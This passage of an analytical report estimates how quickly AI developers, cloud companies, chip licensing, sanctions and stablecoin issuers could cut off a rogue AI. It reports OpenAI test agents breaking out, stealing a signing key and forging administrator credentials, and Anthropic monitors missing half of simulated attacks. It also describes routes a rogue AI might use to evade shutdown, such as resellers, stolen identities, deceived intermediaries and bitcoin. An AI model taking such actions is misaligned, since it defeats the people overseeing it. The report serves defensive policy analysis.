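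In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company thought its repairs were nearly finished when it sent the engineers, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, disagreed and asked for more, according to the official who spoke to Axios.

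This outside check matters because a shutdown protects people only while it lasts, and a company loses money every day its best product is offline. OpenAI had no such check in July, when it decided on its own to restart its tests and its agents were back on the internet within hours. But the June talks involved many agencies over a single technical problem, and the members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick had to ask who had the authority to restore access. Officials may hesitate to order the next shutdown if they expect it to drag on because nobody has settled how to end it.

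### The half-hour rule

OpenAI has since described a more specific shutdown procedure than any other developer has. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after an automated monitor detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page security and research staff at any hour. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, after which OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

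If staff used both half-hours in full, they would order a pause about an hour after the monitor noticed the problem. By comparison, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours on 19 July to begin stopping the test runs, and the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from access to one Hugging Face machine to administrator rights over a group of servers.

The rule makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. Its effect still depends largely on what counts as a false alarm, since staff who trace an alert to a hacking test, as those on call in June did, might sincerely call it false. OpenAI is writing a protocol that should leave less to individual judgment by defining which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause activity or approve restarting it. It is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

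OpenAI estimated in hindsight that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the July breach. If staff had paused the agents an hour after the page, the agents would probably never have entered Hugging Face. They might still have reached the internet, which they did three days before the breach, because "more than a day" could be more or less than three days.

The half hour starts only when a monitor notices something. Anthropic also uses AI systems to watch its models, and in one test it ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each to see whether these monitors would catch them. The monitors missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The attacks were designed for the test, so real misbehaviour might be easier to spot. But a rogue AI that the monitors missed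 could run for weeks before the half hour even started.

Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately after it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but it gives no deadline for confirming one. It is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets a business halt one or all of the agents in its account and block their credentials. The switch works only on agents that the business manages through the product.

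| Action | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws two models from all customers | Under 5 hours from the order | Done, June 2026 |
| OpenAI begins stopping test runs | 5.5 hours from the alert | Done, July 2026 |
| OpenAI shuts down a whole model family | About 3 days, plus 6 to find the last version | Done, July 2026 |
| OpenAI notifies staff of worrying behaviour | Within 30 minutes after a monitor picks it up | Goal |
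| OpenAI's staff pause the activity | Within 30 minutes of the page, unless the alarm is false | Rule, no published case |
| OpenAI's systems end a test that staff ignore | A "short period" | Under construction |

The planned times are much shorter than the demonstrated ones, partly because they are for smaller tasks. Pausing one test takes less work than stopping every copy of a model, and OpenAI has not set a target time for stopping every copy.

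### Chips that need a licence to run

These procedures all require the developer to cooperate and to control the servers. The off-switch could instead be built into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios. In the simplest version, each chip would check a digitally signed licence and stop working when it expired. To shut down a rogue AI, the issuer would refuse to renew the licences of the chips it runs on, which would not require entering the data centre or persuading its owner.

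The shorter each licence, the sooner a refusal to renew it would stop the AI's chips. With 30-day licences that expire on evenly spread dates, the chips would run for another 15 days on average after the refusal, and some for the full 30. With one-day licences, they would all stop within a day, but honest users' chips would also stop whenever the renewal service had a long outage.

Some chips already have such mechanisms, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them. The issuer would also have to protect the key that signs the licences, since anyone who stole it could issue their own. Such a theft is a realistic worry, because OpenAI's agents stole a signing key in July and used it to forge administrator credentials.

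The issuer would still have to find out which chips the AI was using, so licensing would speed up the shutdown itself but not detection or attribution. If the AI rented part of a data centre, refusing licences for the whole building would also stop other customers' work. Chips without the licensing mechanism would keep running. If a rogue AI had a third of its compute on such chips, licensing could cut off at most two thirds, and the AI could rebuild from the remaining third.

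The countries with access to advanced chips would therefore have to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip. The June withdrawal may have made that agreement harder to reach. Nolan quotes French and British politicians who took the withdrawal as a warning against depending on technology that another government can switch off. They would have the same reason to object to a chip that stops working without a foreign licence.

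## How fast do cloud companies cut off an abusive customer?

Once a rogue AI runs on rented machines, its developer can't switch it off, so the companies that own the machines have to. Some of their responses take minutes because they are fully automated. Others take days or months, and a few hosts make their money by promising not to respond at all.

### From a warning to a closed account

A suspension starts when the cloud company's software spots a warning sign, such as a leaked password, an odd payment or a sudden jump in usage, or when an outsider, such as a victim, a bank or the police, complains. The company can then restrict the account so that the customer cannot start new machines while staff investigate. If they conclude that the customer is abusive, they stop the machines and close the account.

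Software can spot familiar problems and impose the first restrictions. Companies have good reason to leave the later steps to people, because switching off a hospital's servers over a false alarm could do more harm than real abuse would.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides the work with the customer when a customer accidentally publishes an access key, a secret code that lets software control a cloud account. When AWS finds the key, its systems automatically restrict what anyone can do with it, open a support case and notify the customer. The customer then has to delete the key and look for anything an intruder has set up. AWS leaves the key active because the customer's own programs may depend on it.

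AWS calls these restrictions a quarantine. The list of blocked actions, which AWS last edited in March 2026, includes starting machines, creating users and sending requests to the AI models that Amazon hosts. Machines already running stay on. If a rogue AI had already started machines in a stolen account, a quarantine would limit its growth there, but the AI could keep running until the customer or Amazon's staff found them.

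### Minutes for a leaked key

In 2023, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published keys to decoy Amazon accounts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* reports that GitHub's scanner found the keys and alerted Amazon, which applied the quarantine within two minutes of the leak. About four minutes after that, an intruder's software began exploring the account.

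The quarantine would have stopped the intruder, so the researchers removed it to see what would happen. The intruder's software then sent more than 400 commands in seven minutes and started large machines in several regions to mine cryptocurrency. A response that relied on somebody reading an email would have come too late. Amazon responded in time because it acted on the leak itself, without waiting for signs of an attack.

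The intruders kept mining despite the quarantine. Between 30 August and 6 October 2023, Unit 42 counted 474 machines mining for the same group, most likely in the accounts of other Amazon customers. The researchers suspect the group had found those customers' keys in places the automatic scanning did not cover. They believe the operation had been running since at least December 2020, which would mean the group kept finding machines for nearly three years even though Amazon could close one of its routes within minutes.

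Amazon has since extended the quarantine, but after an expansion in October 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig pointed out that it still restricted only a limited set of actions. According to an article on the news aggregator ThreatCluster, the company Truffle Security also found that hundreds of leaked Amazon root keys, which give very broad control over an account, still worked.

### Hours for a phishing site

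A phishing site imitates a real login page to steal passwords. Defenders usually need longer to deal with one than with a leaked key, because they first have to find it. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked large phishing attacks from beginning to end. Its data covered 4.8 million victims and more than 400,000 web addresses, according to KnowBe4's *Phishing Golden Hour*. The average attack lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim, and defenders took an average of nine hours to detect an attack and start responding.

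The 21 hours don't measure how long hosts took to remove the sites, because some attackers may have abandoned sites that were still online, and browser warnings may have kept victims away from others. The nine hours are more useful here because they approximate a detection lag. They suggest that an attack could do much of its damage before anybody responded, even with a whole industry looking for phishing.

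A rogue AI that attacked people might also attract attention in about nine hours. One that paid its bills and did freelance work under a false name would probably take far longer to detect, because nobody would have an obvious reason to complain.

### Days when staff have to decide

In some cases, a cloud company knows who the customer is and has to judge whether to suspend them. Amazon gave the social network Parler notice before suspending it in January 2021, and Parler later returned to the internet. Notice is fair to a business, which can use the time to argue its case or move its data, but a rogue AI could use that time to copy itself to another company's machines. Cloud companies would therefore need to suspend a rogue AI without notice, which they can do only if they suspect that the customer is one.

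AI companies make similar decisions when they ban users. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes attackers who used Claude to break into organisations, with Claude doing roughly 80–90% of the work. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic investigated for ten days, during which it banned the attackers' accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

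Each ban may have taken only moments, but the attackers could keep using any account that Anthropic had not yet connected to them, so some accounts may have stayed open for most of the ten days. The attackers had also been active for some time before the investigation began.

Anthropic could instead have waited until it had found every account and then banned them all at once. Immediate bans reduce early harm but warn the attackers that they have been detected. Waiting avoids that warning and may let the company ban more of the attackers' accounts, but the attack continues in the meantime.

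If an AI gathers compute slowly, investigating before cutting it off can leave it with less compute than acting at once. Suppose its compute doubles every 21 days, as in the invented case of the stolen payment card. If institutions immediately remove half of it, the remaining half grows to about 70% of the original amount within ten days. If they spend those ten days investigating and then remove three quarters, only about 35% is left. Waiting is better in this example, provided that the AI does not notice the investigation and does nothing drastic in the meantime. Institutions cannot safely assume either condition, particularly if the AI might be preparing a fast strike.

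Banning an account also works only if the AI needs one. The attackers in the espionage campaign relied on Claude for most of the work, so a ban stopped most of it until they could find another account or model. A rogue AI with a copy of its own weights would not need an account at an AI company.

### Why one suspension misses so much

A cloud company that closes an account often does not know about the customer's accounts elsewhere. Privacy rules and commercial caution discourage it from asking competitors. If it hosted one account out of twenty, it would see as little of the overall activity as Modal's customer did in July.

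Resellers make it harder to know who the customer is. A reseller rents machines from a large provider and rents them out to its own customers, so the provider may know only the reseller's name. A complaint then has to pass through each company in the chain, and any of them can delay it. *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), by the cybercrime monitoring company Intel 471, lists layers of resellers among the reasons criminal hosting is hard to shut down. It adds that criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers, often from ordinary cloud companies, instead of depending on their own machines.

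Weak identity checks let a banned customer return under a new name, and some hosts do not check identity at all. Recorded Future (2025), another company that tracks online threats, describes a host registered in Switzerland that advertises that it does no checks.

Even careless hosts have to connect to the rest of the internet, and smaller hosts buy that connection from larger network companies. The larger companies can therefore cut off many bad hosts at once. Recorded Future found that more than a dozen hosts with a lot of criminal activity used the same German company, aurologic. About half of the network addresses of Aeza, a Russian host under US sanctions, were reachable through aurologic.

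At least one network company has used this power. In July 2024, the organisation Qurium published a report on a Russian disinformation network that relied on Aeza, among others. By August, the British company DataCamp had ended its contract with Aeza, which then turned to aurologic. The response took weeks, and Aeza stayed online.

aurologic's chief executive defended the connection to Aeza on public forums. He argued that the sanctioned parent company was not aurologic's contractual customer, that the volume of abuse was low and that aurologic complied with German law. There is a reasonable principle behind this position, since network companies that disconnected others on mere suspicion would cut off many innocent users and would have to act as judges. Recorded Future accepts neutrality as a foundation of the internet but argues that it has become an excuse for doing nothing. The argument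 against aurologic is stronger where a government has already named the host in a sanctions list, because aurologic would then not have to judge for itself.

### Can governments force a slow host?

"Bulletproof" hosts rent servers to criminals and promise to ignore complaints. Virtualine, one of the busiest, took in almost a fifth of the illicit inflow that researchers tracked in 2026, according to Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) alleges that Virtualine kept a customer, and helped it build a second site, after receiving notices about sexual images of children on the customer's server. The notices began in January 2026 and came from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, a US child-protection centre and a victim's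 lawyer. Virtualine also advertised that if police asked about a customer, it would move that customer's servers to a company with no visible link to it.

Governments have acted against several such hosts since early 2025. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) summarizes many of the cases below.

| Host | Government action | What followed |
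|---|---|---|
| Zservers | US, UK and Australian sanctions, February 2025 | Dutch police seized 127 servers the same week |
| Stark Industries | EU sanctions, 20 May 2025 | New name within 9 days; Dutch authorities seized over 800 servers about a year later |
| Aeza | US sanctions, 1 July 2025 | Began moving its network addresses within 24 hours |
| Media Land | US, UK and Australian sanctions, 19 November 2025 | Its operator's hosting service failed in late April 2026 |
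| Virtualine | FBI seizure of its web address, October 2026 | The customer's second site was still online when officials announced the seizure |

Sanctions by themselves did little to stop Stark Industries. Journalists published the plan to sanction its owners twelve days before the EU acted, and the company had begun in April to move its Russian operations to another firm. After the sanctions, it kept operating under a new name and through a Dutch company. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) judged the sanctions "largely ineffective" and found no lasting disruption to its service.

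The sanctions did, however, give Dutch investigators a crime to pursue. In May 2026 they arrested two men on suspicion of breaking the sanctions and seized the servers, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026). One of the companies involved, MIRhosting, denied the allegations and said it had supplied only space, power and a network connection and had suspended its service to the Dutch firm. If the investigators are right, the host kept its machines for about a year after the sanctions.

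Aeza moved even faster than Stark. Somebody registered a new Serbian company within hours of the US announcement, and Aeza started transferring addresses to it within a day. By 3 July 2025, a British company called Hypercore had appeared with direct links to Aeza's network. Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops* reports that the United States sanctioned Hypercore too, but only in November, 139 days after it appeared. If an AI's compute doubled every 21 days, actions taken 139 days apart would each have to remove about 99% of its compute to shrink it.

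Seizing machines worked faster where police could reach them. The Dutch police took Zservers' machines in the same week as the sanctions, although they had presumably been preparing for much longer. Governments can also seize machines before imposing sanctions. In May 2026, European police took down the servers of First VPN, a service that hid the origin of ransomware attacks, and US sanctions followed in July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). Seizing first seems better, because announcing sanctions gives a host time to move whatever is still running.

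Media Land's machines were in Russia, out of reach of the governments that sanctioned it. Intel 471 found a Russian court record from 30 April 2026 showing that Media Land's operator was under house arrest in a payment fraud case. His hosting service had failed a few days earlier, and regular customers left. The house arrest is a more likely cause of the failure than the sanctions, which had been in force for five months by then. A host can therefore be vulnerable to its own government even if it ignores all others, but foreign officials can't count on that government to act, let alone within days.

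Sanctions can be very effective against people who use their own names. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost the use of an Amazon account, a credit card and a Microsoft-hosted email account after the United States sanctioned her in 2025 (Whittaker, 2026, *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions*). Companies could find every account because she had never hidden them. A rogue AI would have no legal name to put on a sanctions list, so officials would have to list its human helpers, companies or payment addresses instead, and it could replace some of those.

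The crackdown has changed the market without ending it. Intel 471 found that customers had moved from the few long-established hosts to a larger number of newcomers. This may make any one host easier to remove, since newcomers have less experience and fewer connections, but each removal affects a smaller share of customers.

Bulletproof hosts would probably be of limited use to a rogue AI. They mainly host websites, spam operations and servers that control malware, which need little computing power compared with a large AI model. An AI might keep a relay or a backup there but would have trouble finding enough GPUs. It would more likely have to get them from ordinary cloud companies, which do answer complaints, or from their resellers.

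### Do cloud companies have to know their customers?

Banks in most countries must verify who their customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud companies in January 2024. American providers and their foreign resellers would have to run programmes to identify foreign customers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). They would also have to report certain transactions that could help a foreign customer train a large AI model.

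The rule has made little visible progress since then. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, written in 2026, still describes the final version as forthcoming and says providers would have a year to comply after publication. Even if the department had published the rule at the start of December 2026, cloud companies would not have had to follow it until December 2027.

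The department has moved faster on hardware. According to VOVE ID, by January 2026 it had made customer checks a condition of licenses to export advanced AI chips. These checks apply to the supply of chips, and an AI renting a server is several steps further down the supply chain.

The cloud rule would help most after a company had found one bad account. With verified names and payment details on file, staff could search for the same customer's other accounts, which would help them identify the customer faster and cut off more of its accounts. The requirement for resellers would also help, by identifying the customers behind machines that the large provider now knows only as the reseller's.

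It would be less effective at keeping a rogue AI out. The AI in the invented case had a stolen identity, and an AI with a willing human helper could have a genuine one. If the identity belonged to an American, the rules for foreign customers would not apply. The reporting duty covers training large models, but a rogue AI would mainly need to run copies of an existing model. An AI that failed a check at one company could also try the next, as Claude did with email providers.

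## How fast can money be frozen?

A rogue AI that rents machines has to keep paying for them, so freezing its money could stop its servers even if nobody knew where they were. How long a freeze takes depends mostly on the kind of money. The company behind a stablecoin can block an address within an hour, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in the same way. A bank can hold a transfer if the victim complains in time. Sanctions can bind thousands of banks at once, but they took four days to hit one target and almost three years to stop another.

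### Recalling a bank transfer

After a fraudulent bank transfer, the money often sits in the recipient's account for a while. The sender's bank can send the recipient's bank a request to return it, known as a recall. The recipient's bank risks a dispute with its customer if the request is mistaken, so the sender's bank may have to promise in writing to cover any loss.

In the United States, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team can help get money frozen. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes the steps. The victim asks their bank to recall the transfer and files an online complaint with its details. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team contacts a named person at the recipient's bank and asks for a freeze. If the money has already moved to another bank and the team knows which one, it can ask that bank too. For transfers abroad, the team works with the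 US Treasury's financial crime unit and foreign police.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the team's latest results. The international loss in this table is the FBI's overall figure minus its domestic figure.

| Transfers in 2025 | Cases | Attempted theft | Amount frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
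| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

The share was only nine percentage points lower when the money crossed a border. But the team chose which cases to pursue, presumably picking those where it had a chance of catching the money. The amount it froze equals about 3% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported losing to online crime in 2025. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which bank recalls mostly cannot reach. Even without the cryptocurrency losses, the figure is only about 7%.

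One of the FBI's examples shows why a known contact at the bank matters. In August 2025, home buyers sent over $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their lawyers. The real lawyers tried to contact the recipient's bank, without success. After the FBI team asked for a freeze, the bank confirmed that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

A freeze can also catch money that arrives later. In March 2025, the team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and warned the sending bank, which recalled the transfer. The account's owner was a victim of a different scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A rogue AI might similarly move money through people it had deceived, and banks could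 freeze those people's accounts without identifying the AI.

Recalls work less well when the money goes to many accounts at once. The FBI reports that criminals who take over a bank account may make 50 or more payments simultaneously, to different accounts at several banks. A recall also starts with a complaint, and the customers of an AI that earned its money from freelance work would have no reason to file one.

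### How a stablecoin issuer blocks an address

Cryptocurrencies exist as entries on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. An address on a blockchain works like an account number. Anyone who has the address's private key, a secret code, can spend the money there.

Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, USDT and USDC, can each blacklist an address so that it can no longer send their coin. A blacklisted address can still receive USDT, but not USDC. Tether can then also delete the address's balance. According to the security company BlockSec, a freeze needs no court order, but a seizure typically does. In a seizure, Tether destroys the frozen coins and issues new ones to the government.

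The blockchain enforces a freeze almost immediately once Tether approves it. Getting that approval can take longer, because on at least one network more than one person has to sign. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals An Analytical Report* (2025) found a significant lag between the start of a freeze and its enforcement, and warned that criminals were already exploiting it.

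*The Tether Freeze Regime*, by the blockchain analysis company Bitquery, measures a longer delay, from when an address first receives money to when it is frozen. It covers all 11,085 freezes that Tether made on the Ethereum and Tron networks between November 2017 and 12 August 2026, and also calculates how much of the money had left before the freeze.

| Time from first receipt to freeze | Share gone, Ethereum | Share gone, Tron |
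|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41% | 72% |
| 8–30 days | 72% | 82% |
| 31–180 days | 72% | 95% |
| Over 180 days | 88% | 99% |

Bitquery probably goes too far in concluding that Tether's success depends almost entirely on its speed. Its figures include ordinary spending, and somebody who has used an address for six months will have spent much of the money that way, whether or not they feared a freeze. The totals also depend heavily on a few huge addresses; on Ethereum, nothing had left the median address before the freeze. But these objections don't easily explain why, even when Tether acted within seven days, between two fifths and almost three quarters of the money had gone.

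Only about a fifth of Tether's freezes in 2026 came within that first week. Tether now freezes many more addresses than it used to, but this share has barely improved. The delay would probably be even longer if a rogue AI had stolen nothing and nobody was looking for its address.

### Must an issuer wait for a court?

Until recently, Circle's policy was to freeze funds only after a court order. On 1 April 2026, hackers stole about $285 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. They converted much of it into USDC and moved tens of millions of dollars of the USDC to Ethereum through Circle's own transfer service. The news site Unchained reported that this took several hours during the American working day and that Circle did not intervene. A security researcher said the hackers had held USDC in several wallets for one to three hours before converting it.

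Drift's customers blamed Circle, and some brought a class action, according to *Circle Sued Over Drift Protocol Hack as Solana Faces Market Uncertainty* (Miller, 2026). Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, objected to a private company freezing money at its own discretion, Fortune (2026) reported. Another Circle executive, Dante Disparte, argued that the real problem was how slow the law is and asked for clearer rules on rapid action, according to *Circle Explains Why It Didn’t Freeze Stolen USDC* (Okoth, 2026).

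Circle's policy of waiting for a court order is defensible, because a company that freezes money on suspicion is both investigating and ruling on the case, and the owner may be innocent. But no ordinary court process takes less than three hours, so the policy means giving up on thefts like this one. CryptoSlate's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* points out that days earlier the company had frozen legitimate accounts in a sealed civil case. Circle had followed its rule in both cases, but critics could say that both outcomes were wrong.

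Almost seven months later, Circle acted much faster.

### The Binance theft of October 2026

On Thursday 29 October, hackers stole about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Donnelly (2026) explains in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the hackers wrote, so they did not need to steal its private keys. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes.

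| Time after the main theft | Event |
|---|---|
| 37 minutes | Tether freezes $971 million |
| 40 minutes | Circle freezes $823 million |
| About 1 hour | The two companies have frozen about $2.4 billion |
| 1 day | The total reaches $2.84 billion, about 44% |
| 2 days | The FBI blames North Korea |
| 7 days | The share is still about 44% |
| About 4 weeks | US prosecutors ask for permanent forfeiture of $1.1 billion |

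The first two times come from Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relies on the tracing company TRM Labs. The one-hour figure comes from EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). Donnelly gives the total after a day. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) cites Elliptic, another tracing company, for the seventh day.

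Press accounts differ on how fast the response was because they measure from different starting points. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion "in 30 minutes". If Tether's first freeze came 37 minutes after the main theft, those 30 minutes must be counted from a later point, perhaps Binance's request for help.

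The share of money frozen hardly changed between the first day and the seventh. Apparently, nearly all the money that could be frozen was frozen within a day, and most of that within an hour. The attackers kept most of the rest in currencies with no issuer. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* puts these holdings at roughly $2.4 billion, and Donnelly puts them at $3.33 billion.

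Circle could evidently have acted within hours in the Drift case too, so the obstacle in April was its policy, not its technology. Weeks and Kharif report that both companies responded to requests from Binance and the US government. Neither waited for the FBI to name the attackers. As in the Hugging Face break-in, the defenders could cut off the activity before they knew who was behind it.

In most circumstances, the response to a rogue AI would be slower. That theft was the largest on record, and the victim knew exactly which money was missing and whom to call. Two companies issued 86% of all stablecoins, so contacting both covered most of the market. An AI with $50,000 in earnings would attract far less attention. Tether does freeze amounts of that size (its median freeze on Ethereum is about $53,000), but it usually takes more than a week.

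Court orders made the freezes more secure but not faster. Halvorsen's *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain* (2026) reports that an Abu Dhabi court had issued a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion by late November. The court also ordered 18 firms, including Circle, to keep stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). Thompson's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (2026) describes the American attempt to take permanent ownership of the USDC that Circle had frozen. If the companies had waited for any of these steps, the thieves would have had about three weeks to exchange the coins.

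### Why so little of the Bybit money was frozen

The same North Korean group had earlier stolen from another exchange, Bybit, which also noticed quickly, but its partners froze a much smaller share of the money. The hackers took about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025, nearly all of it in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Bybit announced the theft the same day.

The FBI named the attackers five days after the theft. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) asked exchanges and other companies to block transactions from about 50 addresses. By then, the thieves had already converted some of the money into bitcoin and other currencies and spread it across thousands of addresses. The list could therefore cover only a small part of them, although companies could use it to start tracing the rest.

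On 4 March, eleven days after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said the thieves had converted 83% of the money into bitcoin. Investigators could still trace 77% of the stolen money but had lost track of 20%, and only 3% was frozen. By 21 April, the frozen share had risen to just under 4%, and the share they had lost track of had risen to almost 28%.

Tracing stolen money is much easier than stopping it. Anyone could watch most of the money stolen from Bybit move on public ledgers, but for weeks hardly anyone could stop it.

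In the Ronin theft, by contrast, the victim was slow to notice. On 23 March 2022, North Korean hackers took cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million from Ronin, a network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. Its operators found out on 29 March, after a user could not withdraw money. The FBI named the group responsible on 14 April. By September, investigators had recovered about $30 million.

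| Theft | Time to notice | Time to FBI attribution | Share frozen or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 6 days | 22 days | About 5% within 6 months |
| Bybit, February 2025 | Same day | 5 days | 3% after 11 days, 4% after 2 months |
| Binance, October 2026 | Under 40 minutes | 2 days | 44% after 1 day |

Bybit noticed its theft days sooner than Ronin's operators did, yet a similarly small share of the stolen money was stopped in both cases. The Binance thieves lost a far larger share, probably because much of the money was in stablecoins when the freezes began. Three cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that early detection helps much less when no company can freeze the money.

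Thieves can steal money much faster than they can launder it. Binance's money left in 20 minutes, but the thieves then had to turn billions of dollars into something they could spend. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expected this to take months, according to *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (Condon, 2026). Investigators who miss the first hour therefore have another chance whenever the money passes through a company that can stop it.

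### Money with no issuer

No company controls a blacklist for bitcoin or ether. To seize them, the authorities need the private key or the help of a company that holds the coins for its customers. The FBI obtained a private key and used it to recover most of the ransom from the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company.

Exchanges are the usual intermediaries. An exchange typically keeps its customers' coins at addresses it controls, so it can refuse a withdrawal as a bank would. It can do so within minutes of a warning that identifies the deposit. Tracing companies try to send such warnings quickly, and TRM Labs runs an alert network to do so. Redbord told EconoTimes that recovering more of the Binance money now depended on finding it at exchanges in time.

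Investigators often lose track of money before that point. Bitquery looked at what had left the addresses that Tether froze within a week. It could name the destination of about two fifths of that money on Ethereum and less than a quarter on Tron. Some of the rest may have reached exchanges at unlabelled addresses, but nobody would have known which exchanges to warn.

An exchange can also stop all withdrawals at once. Binance did this after the theft and expected to restore them within a day or two, according to AP's *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance* (2026). This protects the money still on the exchange but doesn't recover what has already left, and it prevents every honest customer from withdrawing. Anthropic similarly suspended its models for everyone in June because it could not identify foreign users in time.

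Some networks can be overridden in an emergency. Arbitrum, which runs on top of Ethereum, has a small elected Security Council that can change the system in a crisis. Basis Desk reports that after the Binance theft, the council moved stolen assets without the attackers' key. So even a currency without an issuer can be seized if someone has the authority to override its network, though nobody has that authority over Bitcoin.

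The Abu Dhabi court served its freezing order on about 26,000 addresses by sending legal notices over the blockchain. An exchange that later receives money from one of those addresses will find it hard to claim it didn't know about the order, but the notices cannot stop a thief from spending the coins.

No issuer could freeze a rogue AI's bitcoin, but the AI would still have to pay for servers. Many large cloud companies ask for a card or a bank account, so the AI would have to convert bitcoin through an intermediary every time a bill came, unless it found a host that accepts bitcoin directly. It could not wait years between conversions, as a thief with billions can, because it would need servers every day.

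### How long sanctions take

Banks, issuers and exchanges freeze particular accounts, whereas a sanctions designation covers everything a named party owns within the sanctioning government's jurisdiction. This includes accounts the government does not know about, because each bank has to search for them itself. Sanctions can therefore cover much more than a single freeze, but they take time to prepare and bind only some of the world's companies.

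The fastest large freeze was of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later, the United States, the European Commission and several allies announced that they would act against the reserves, and on 28 February the US Treasury banned dealings with the bank. The allies froze about $300 billion, roughly half of the reserves.

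It took four days because most of the work was already done. Governments had spent weeks preparing sanctions while Russian troops gathered at the border. Nobody had to trace the money, because the owner was known and had used its own name, and a small number of institutions held the funds. Even so, the freeze missed the other half, largely because Russia had expected trouble and moved it into gold and Chinese currency in the years before the war.

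The first sanctions listing for thieves usually comes later. The US Treasury added an address from the Ronin theft to its sanctions list on 14 April 2022, which was 22 days after the theft and 16 days after anyone noticed it. The thieves had already begun to move the money, and they continued afterwards.

#### Garantex and its successor

The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, on 5 April 2022 for handling criminal money. American companies had to stop dealing with it, but its Russian customers did not, and it stayed in business for another 35 months.

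On 6 March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's web addresses and servers. Tether blocked about $28 million in USDT at around the same time, and Garantex suspended its services. These actions stopped Garantex in a day, which the sanctions alone had not done in almost three years. The sanctions did give companies a legal reason to refuse Garantex's business, and they probably made it easier for governments to justify the seizure.

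Garantex's operators had prepared for the seizure. According to the Treasury, they moved customers and money to Grinex, a new exchange that Garantex employees had created. The Treasury sanctioned Grinex on 14 August 2025, a little over five months after the seizure. The company that replaced the Russian host Aeza also operated for months before the United States sanctioned it. Both organisations rebuilt themselves much faster than the government could impose new sanctions.

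#### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum that mixes many users' coins to hide where each one came from. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 8 August 2022 because North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder money. But no company ran the core of the program and nobody could switch it off, so the sanctions could only discourage people from using it.

Companies disagreed about what the listing required. Schwartz (2022) found that major firms reacted differently and that Tether chose not to block the program's addresses. Each company may therefore make its own decision days or months after the government does, or refuse to act.

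Tether changed its approach in December 2023, when it announced a policy of freezing addresses on the US sanctions list. Bitquery found that by August 2026 Tether had frozen all 180 of the listed addresses in Bitquery's data, including some that belonged to Garantex. Bitquery takes this as evidence that Tether's usual delays come from not knowing which addresses to freeze. That is plausible, since a list removes the need to search, but Bitquery could not measure how long Tether took to freeze each address after it was listed.

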